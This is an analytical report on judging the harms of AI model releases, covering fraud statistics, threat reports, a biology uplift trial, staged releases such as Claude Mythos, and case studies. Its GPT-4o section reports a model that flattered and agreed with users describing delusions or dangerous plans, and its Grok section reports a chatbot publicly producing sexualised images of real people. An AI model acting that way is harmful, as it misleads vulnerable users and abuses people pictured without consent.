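An open-weight release is harder to assess later because the weights stay available permanently. A developer that hosts its model can count its users, search its records for abuse and measure what changed after a fix. Once it publishes the weights, it can't see most uses. Tse and colleagues note that it can no longer monitor deployments or trace an incident to its source, and that users get a correction only if they choose to install it. An evaluator who finds few reports of harm therefore can't tell whether few harms occurred.

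The assessment also has no natural end date. If use of a model halves every year, a review after one year covers half of its lifetime use, and a review after three years covers 87.5 percent. The total is also harder to estimate because people may later remove the safeguards, combine the model with new tools or train another model on its outputs. However, the old model's continued availability may add little to the net effect once a better open-weight model is available, because most people still using it could switch.

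The developer also cannot withdraw the model if someone finds a problem after release. The finding can only inform the next release and the defences against this one, so the developer needs to do more of its testing beforehand.

### The case for helping others catch up

The spread of AI capabilities is harmful only if its consequences are bad. Many people want more of it, arguing that it increases competition, supports independent research and limits the concentration of power.

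Cheap open-weight models give customers an alternative to the leading developers. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking exaggerates their popularity, since most Claude customers do not go through OpenRouter. Prices are better evidence. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saving is smaller against cheaper closed models. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Price competition may also put pressure on developers to move faster, and an evaluator would have to weigh that against the benefit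 to customers.

The argument from research is stronger. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims without its permission. AISI, which warns about open-weight models' cyber abilities, relies on such models for some of its own safety research. But this work does not always require a frontier model, and a developer could give only selected researchers access to the weights, as Meta tried to do with LLaMA.

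Supporters also fear that a few companies or governments will control a technology everyone depends on. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, cites two projects in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026): a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models, and a Swiss consortium that trained a public model and released all of it. Neither depended on a frontier developer's decision to publish its weights, so these examples are better evidence for openness in general than for any of the disputed releases.

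Releasing frontier weights also spreads power unevenly, because running them takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, and running the model would take more. Companies, universities and governments can afford that, but most individuals can't. Smaller models eventually bring similar abilities within their reach. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A company can also change strategy and keep its weights private. In April 2026, three years after the LLaMA leak, Meta released its Muse Spark model through an interface without publishing the weights.

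## How much misuse and user harm can be traced to releases?

The best-documented abuse of a released system is the wave of sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X in early 2026. Americans reported losing $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, but no public figures break that loss down by model. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame on GPT-4o, but nobody can tell from OpenAI's published figures whether the model caused such crises. The evidence on biological weapons comes from trials and blocked attempts, because investigators have not publicly linked any biological attack to a released model.

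### Four links between a harm and a release

A harm counts against a release only if four things are true:

1. The harm occurred. A blocked attempt is evidence of risk, but it is not itself a harm.
2. Someone used this model, rather than some other AI tool.
3. The model made a difference. Without that kind of help, the harm would have been smaller or later, or would not have happened.
4. No available substitute would have served. If another model or ordinary software would have done as well, the harm would have happened without the release.

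As a rough calculation,

harm due to the release = H × u × d × s

where H is the total harm of some type, u is the share in which someone used the model, d is the share of that which depended on such help, and s is the share of the remainder for which no substitute was available. Suppose a type of fraud costs $100 million a year. Offenders used the model in 20 percent of it, needed the help in half of those cases, and could not have found it elsewhere in a tenth of the rest. The release then accounts for $1 million.

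The last share falls as rivals catch up.

| Evidence | Did the harm occur? | Did someone use this model? | Did it make a difference? | Was there no substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Sometimes | Strong evidence | The developer's own judgement | Little evidence |
| Incident databases | As reliable as the news reports behind them | Often | Weak evidence | Little evidence |
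| Police and fraud statistics | Strong evidence, though many victims never report | Victims seldom know | No evidence | No evidence |
| Court cases | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, from chat records | The parties dispute it | Seldom at issue |
| Uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm | No, by design | Yes, by design | Strong evidence | Only for the alternatives in the trial |

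### What developers' threat reports can show

Developers can see what people ask their hosted models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In these cases there is little doubt that harm occurred or that the offenders used Claude.

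It is harder to establish how much Claude added. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and tries to estimate it from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It judges that some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but Anthropic had no comparison group of criminals working without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarised the cyber cases as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. Cheaper attacks can still do a lot of extra harm if criminals carry out more of them.

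The offenders might also have switched to another model, such as an open-weight one that no developer could stop them using. A developer that credits its bans with preventing harm assumes the offenders had no equally good alternative. If they had none, its release was responsible for more of the harm they did before the ban.

In propaganda cases, it is often unclear whether much harm occurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake Israeli think tank, and concludes that the campaign apparently reached relatively small audiences. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes another Russian operation, a sham research centre in Latin America where local employees wrote much of the published material, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. ChatGPT helped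 the operators with other tasks, but crediting it with the centre's whole output would overstate its role.

Threat reports also lack the totals needed to calculate how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A broader study by the company covered 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write malware. Because that figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught, it can't be used to estimate how common misuse is among all users or what share of the world's malware came from Claude. A rise in bans would also be hard to interpret, since it could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection.

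### Fraud statistics

Police have better evidence of losses, but they rarely know which tools the criminals used. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime and $20.9 billion in losses. AI featured in 22,364 of the complaints (2.2 percent), which accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3 percent). Investment scams made up $632 million of that $893 million.

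The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. This is partly because investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, are overrepresented among the AI-related complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average loss was about $145,000 with AI and $118,500 overall. The remaining gap may not be an effect of AI either, since people who lose more may look harder at how they were deceived and so be more likely to notice that AI was used.

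The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved. A victim may recognise a cloned voice, but cannot see how a criminal wrote software. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, although most of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used it to write malware. Some crimes may also be overcounted, because a complaint can mention AI that played only a small part.

An evaluator could try to avoid these labelling problems by looking for a jump in total losses after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, and they reached about $20.9 billion in 2025. If losses had kept rising after 2022 by the same average dollar amount each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. At the same average percentage rate, they would have reached nearly $40 billion. The choice of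 trend therefore determines whether AI appears to have increased losses or greatly reduced them.

Scam centres show how difficult the third link is. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI blames most of it on organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These groups could already write to victims without a chatbot, so to estimate ChatGPT's contribution, an evaluator would need to know how many more people each worker can defraud with it. If developers and police matched banned accounts to victims' complaints, they could at least establish how much money people lost to criminals using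 a particular model.

### Grok and sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI let people on X ask Grok to edit photographs. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in real photographs, mostly women. Grok posted the results publicly, which made the abuse much easier to count than abuse in private chats.

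*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) is an early count by a European non-profit. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers the weeks after X imposed restrictions.

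| Source | Period or date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | 3% of conversations with a Grok image |

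The fall from 65 percent to 3 percent doesn't show how well the restrictions worked, because the two figures measure different things. CCDH counted any image of someone in swimwear or underwear, whether or not the person had agreed. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. A person checked all 2,643 conversations that their AI classifier had flagged and confirmed 1,526, so the classifier alone would have overstated the total by 73 percent. The researchers could not verify consent. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users wrote as if they were the person pictured, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else.

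CCDH's estimate for children is also uncertain because it rests on few cases. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Random sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

Incident databases can introduce their own errors. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes all of the roughly 3 million images as non-consensual, although CCDH had not established that. It also records the whole episode as one incident, so a count of entries would give it the same weight as a single faked photograph.

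Despite these uncertainties, the evidence that the feature made a difference is strong. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Even if every earlier image had been sexualised, the Times estimate implies an increase of about 1.5 million sexualised images. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Musk's publicity contributed to the increase, since the feature was already available before he promoted it.

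People could already make such images with "nudifying" apps, but they had to publish the results somewhere else, whereas a single request to Grok did both. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than images, so that figure is not directly comparable to the number of Grok images, but it seems unlikely that people would have made and published more than a million images elsewhere in nine days.

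This harm was mostly due to how xAI released the feature. xAI could have launched it with the restrictions it added two weeks later, so the natural comparison is with a more restricted release. Those restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private, so some of the abuse may have moved to places where outsiders cannot count it.

Abuse also continued in public, where Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases throughout their five-week study. 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and nine users accounted for 20 percent, so banning a small number of accounts could have prevented a substantial share of the abuse.

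### Biological misuse

For biological weapons there are no attacks to count, so researchers directly measure how much AI models help people do the relevant work. The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus.

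Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Given the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

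Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI were further ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

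Because both groups had the internet, the trial measured what AI adds to ordinary searching, which is close to marginal risk. It did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so someone who completed the tasks could not necessarily carry out an attack. The participants were novices, who may be worse than trained biologists at noticing when a model is wrong. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

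A trial also cannot measure how many people will attempt something dangerous. If ten people a year tried, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 0.10 a year. A model that multiplied each person's chance by 1.4 would raise that to 0.14, and if it also doubled the number of people who tried, the total would be 0.28. In the trial, people with AI were more likely to start tasks, which is a small hint that the number of attempts could matter as much as the success rate.

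Developers have some evidence of attempted misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of activity, including biological misuse, and the company disrupted every case the report describes. Outsiders still don't know whether the people involved could have succeeded, or how many others Anthropic missed.

### GPT-4o and people in crisis

Models can also harm the people who use them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with them, even when they described delusions or dangerous plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later published an account of what had gone wrong.

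That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, arguing that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to help. In November 2025, other plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it in ways that made people emotionally dependent on it.

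Lawsuits can provide evidence that outsiders rarely see, including full conversations and internal documents. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death, and the claim must concern the earlier version of GPT-4o. The safeguards also sometimes failed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, and said it was working to make safeguards reliable in long conversations.

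A conversation can show that a model gave a dangerous reply to a user who later died, but it is much harder to establish that the user would have lived if the model had replied differently. A handful of lawsuits also cannot show whether crises are more common among ChatGPT users than among similar people who don't use it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a typical week, about 0.07 percent of all users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

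Many people have such crises anyway, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it, so these figures are not counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each episode lasted one week, about 0.03 percent of adults would be planning suicide in any given week. If each lasted six weeks, the figure would be 0.16 percent, slightly above OpenAI's. ChatGPT's users also differ from American adults in age and country, and not everyone who is planning suicide mentions it to a chatbot. OpenAI's figure could therefore be higher or lower than it would be if ChatGPT had no effect.

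OpenAI also warns about false positives. Suppose 5 users in every 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flags 4 of them along with 3 of the other 9,995. The measured rate would be 0.07 percent instead of the true 0.05 percent, and nearly half of the flagged users would be healthy, even though the detector wrongly flagged only 0.03 percent of healthy users.

OpenAI compared its models' replies rather than what happened to users. Clinicians judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, and 52 percent fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. But newer models were not necessarily safer. On a separate set of deliberately hard mental-health conversations, automated tests rated 27 percent of the previous GPT-5 version's replies acceptable, compared with 92 percent for the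 October version. A user who had turned to another model instead of GPT-4o might have met similar faults.

To show causation, an evaluator needs a group of similar people who used something else, as researchers had for the painkiller Vioxx. OpenAI is in a good position to create one, because companies routinely test an update by giving it to a random group of users while others keep the old version. It could then compare the rates of crisis in the two groups. If the normal weekly rate is 0.15 percent, OpenAI would need about 1.1 million users in each group, a small fraction of its total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-tenth increase in that rate. False positives would matter less, because the detector would make similar mistakes in both groups. The test would measure an update's effect only relative to the old version, and deaths would still be too rare to study this way.

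### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, a series of computer failures disrupted daily life in the United States. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost services the next day. Conspiracy theories spread online, and many people wondered whether AI was involved.

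*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. In most of these cases there was harm but no sign that anyone had used an AI model to cause it.

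The NSA's outage is indirectly connected to AI. A month earlier, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations had hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after this patching, including the NSA's. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance.

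If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage, but that alone does not show that any release did net harm. An evaluator would need to know which model found the flaws and how its users got access to it. If they used a restricted model such as Claude Mythos, the outage would be a harm from restricted access rather than from a public release. The evaluator would also need to estimate when someone else would have found the same flaws. If criminals would otherwise have found them first, the discovery may have prevented more harm than the outage caused.

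In the same month, attackers breached an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that it was unclear who was responsible. Google had just warned that hackers were using AI in more sophisticated ways, but that general trend is not evidence that these attackers used any AI model.

### Years without a catastrophe

Four years after ChatGPT's release, nobody has publicly blamed a released model for a disaster on the scale that critics most fear. How reassuring this is depends on how likely those critics thought a disaster was.

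If releases had made the chance of a catastrophic biological attack 50 percent a year, there would have been only a 6 percent chance of four years without one, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. If releases had instead raised the chance from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, there would have been a 92 percent chance of four years without an attack, compared with 96 percent if releases had no effect. The record hardly helps to distinguish between these last two possibilities, even though doubling the risk of such an attack would be a very serious harm.

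The record also comes mostly from weaker models. If those models could do little to help a terrorist, their safe record is poor evidence about a model that could help a great deal. People may need years to plan an attack, so some effects of existing releases may not have appeared yet.

If filters and account bans have prevented attacks, a low number of attacks is evidence that those protections work, not that developers could safely remove them. It is especially weak evidence that open-weight models are safe, because users can remove the safeguards themselves and the developer cannot close their accounts.

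## What happened when developers held models back?

To judge an ordinary release, evaluators have to imagine the world without it. The closest they can get to observing that world is when a developer withholds a model or gives it to a few people first, so that the model exists but most outsiders can't use it. Most of the evidence comes from four cases: GPT-2 in 2019, the first Claude in 2022, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

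Models that developers held back are imperfect comparisons, because the evaluator has to imagine what would have happened if they had been released. A later release doesn't show what an earlier one would have done, since by then rivals may have caught up and people have had time to prepare. Developers also tend to hold back the models that worry them most, so the results may not apply to other models. Withholding is also rarely complete, because rivals learn from the announcement what is possible, selected partners get access, and the developer's own staff may keep using the model.

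### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

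In August, OpenAI and outside researchers published a follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which they updated in November. They had monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but no one carrying it out. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version already public. By that measure, the last step of the staged release added little risk.

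However, watching forums can miss misuse. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for a government consultation on Medicaid in Idaho. These made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss withdrew them and published the results, but someone trying to sway the consultation would not have disclosed what they had done.

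On 22 August, while OpenAI was still restricting GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the one being held back. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was six months after OpenAI's announcement, and they had OpenAI's paper to work from, so it might have taken them longer if OpenAI had said nothing. Anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could download theirs during the last eleven weeks of the restriction.

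GPT-2 is the only one of the four models that its developer eventually released in full. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed, which suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Better preparation is a weak alternative explanation, because few websites used the detection tools that researchers had built while OpenAI held the model back.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude that month, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

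OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six to nine months after Anthropic had trained Claude, and Google rushed to respond, as Anthropic had feared. If Claude would have alarmed Google just as much, holding it back delayed that reaction by up to nine months. But Anthropic was little known then, and its chatbot might have attracted much less attention.

This case gives a fairly clean estimate of replacement lag, because OpenAI could not copy a product that Anthropic had neither released nor announced. The estimate is imperfect because Anthropic had published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant in April 2022. The early Claude's equivalence to ChatGPT is also an assumption, since few outsiders could test it.

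### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, describing it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie (Schneier on Security), reports that the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had managed two. Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would use such a model to attack systems faster than anyone could repair them. It therefore limited access to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software first.

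Only nine weeks separated the April announcement from general access in June, although Amodei has cited a four-month delay. The dates explain the difference:

- **February:** Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, according to Amodei's account in Constantin.
- **7 April:** it announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **2 June:** it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.
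- **9 June:** it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5 for selected defenders.
- **12 June to 1 July:** both new models were offline because of US export controls.

Amodei counted from February, but some of the time before April would probably have gone on ordinary testing, so the delay due to safety was between two and four months. In June the public got most of Mythos's general abilities, but its hacking ability stayed largely restricted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic set up Fable 5 so that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

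How quickly rivals caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview depends on what counts as an equivalent. OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within about ten days of the Mythos announcement. In May, Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a reported perfect score. But OpenAI also planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to testers and then to defenders. For misuse, the most important equivalent is a model that people can run without such limits. In October, six months after Mythos was announced and eight months after Anthropic first had it, Anthropic said that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at exploiting flaws.

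This was close to what forecasters expected. In April, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, used an estimated Chinese lag of seven months to predict an equivalent model by November or sooner. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have one within 6 to 12 months.

### Flaws found and fixed

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

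Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

By 2 November the open-source totals, counting flaws of every severity, were as follows.

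| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's broader count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck used the lowest figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It called the result a staggering failure and noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these numbers, found that the figure of 629 includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering Anthropic's report. It also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even the higher figure is only 12 percent of the flaws reported. Neither figure includes repairs that partners made to their own products, which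 outsiders mostly can't count.

The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic's ledger gives a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent, but this covers only the 17 percent of findings that outside firms checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. By contrast, in *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about the analysis tool radare2 and finding no false positives. The maintainer had already fixed everything that OpenAI's security service had found, which suggests that Mythos found flaws that an available substitute had missed. But a second scan with any good tool might also have found new flaws.

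Nobody yet knows how much the head start improved safety. Big companies with paid engineers could use the time well, but in open-source projects, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched when a rival model of similar ability arrived.

### Attacks before and after

VulnCheck keeps a list of security flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added 432 in the first half of 2025, according to its *State of Exploitation*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 for the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous half-year. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45 percent over the same six months, so attackers used a smaller share of them. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

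Rapid7, another security company, found a larger rise. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of serious published flaws had doubled from a year earlier, and the number of newly exploited ones had risen by as much as 40 percent.

Measures of exploitation speed differ even more. Garrity's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. IAPS cites an average that fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports a third-quarter average of three days for serious flaws, based on Rapid7's data. These figures cover different sets of flaws, so they don't form a single trend. The fall that IAPS describes began in 2018, long before Mythos.

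None of this shows what an unrestricted release would have done. The first half of 2026 included only three days of general access, from 9 June until the export controls took effect. The third quarter was the first full quarter with Fable 5 on sale, but its hacking abilities were blocked. AI featured in 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked that quarter, but that share alone does not show whether Fable 5 was involved.

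People also draw opposite conclusions from the flaws that AI found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Yet Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws (1.3 percent), about the same share as for flaws in general. By November they had used two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes the low rate as evidence that the danger was overhyped, but Anthropic was trying to keep the rate low by telling maintainers about the flaws first.

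### Did the restriction work, or was the danger exaggerated?

On 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists already thought the public reaction was overblown. One person with early access said that AI had already been finding more bugs than anyone could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said that most attackers still did not use AI and were very fast without it. The article also reported that Google had just detected a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw for a planned mass attack.

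The specialists' reasons deserve weight, but the lack of apparent harm in the weeks before the article is not evidence against their fears. Only selected defenders had access to Mythos at the time, so criminals would have made little use of it even if the fears were correct.

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model was very dangerous and the restriction worked, that it was very dangerous and the restriction failed, or that the danger was exaggerated. The chance of a quiet six months is 90 percent if the restriction worked, 20 percent if it failed and 95 percent if the danger was exaggerated. After six quiet months, the probabilities of the three explanations become 44 percent, 10 percent and 46 percent. The evaluator now has good reason to doubt that the restriction failed, but still can't tell whether it worked or the danger was exaggerated.

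Researchers could test directly how dangerous Mythos is by randomly assigning people with ordinary hacking skills to use either Mythos or the best public model, then asking them to break into unpatched copies of real systems. Some weaker evidence already exists. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test in which the security company AISLE got small, free models to detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE showed the models the faulty sections of code, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. Schneier and Lie also wanted to know how often Mythos raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output, because a model that raises many is much less useful to an unskilled attacker.

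The arrival of GLM-5.3 allows another test. An evaluator could compare attacks on software that Glasswing partners had checked with attacks on similar unchecked software, before and after criminals could use a model of that ability. If attacks rise mainly on the unchecked software, the danger was real and the head start helped. If they rise on both, the head start was not enough. If they rise on neither, the danger was probably exaggerated. An evaluator could also compare the first group of partners with the second, which got access eight weeks later. However, Anthropic did not choose partners at random, and attackers may move from well-defended targets to weaker ones, which would make the programme look more protective than it was.

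Both comparisons need incident records that show which flaw the attackers used, when the victim patched it and whether AI was involved. IAPS recommended a US Bureau of Cyber Statistics for this kind of work. It would also help to record how often different people find the same flaw. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. If other people are finding the same flaws without Mythos, attackers can probably find them too, so withholding the model prevents less harm and patching quickly matters more.

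### Objections to restricted access

Critics objected that Anthropic alone was deciding who could defend themselves. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the public was relying on a few private actors who did not answer to it. Schneier and Lie accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but argued that no company should choose which critical systems to protect first.

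Anthropic replied that it had briefed the US government from the start. The government later showed that it could overrule the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the June export controls barred foreign nationals from using the new models, and that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The controls limited the company's power but also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who had just received it.

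The other main objection was that the restriction shut out people who needed the model. Some open-source developers wanted every defender to have it. IAPS noted that the first partners apparently did not include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, whose equipment controls power grids and factories. Schneier and Lie argued that 50 companies could not replace the whole research community, because finding flaws in, say, a medical device takes specialist knowledge that large software companies may lack.

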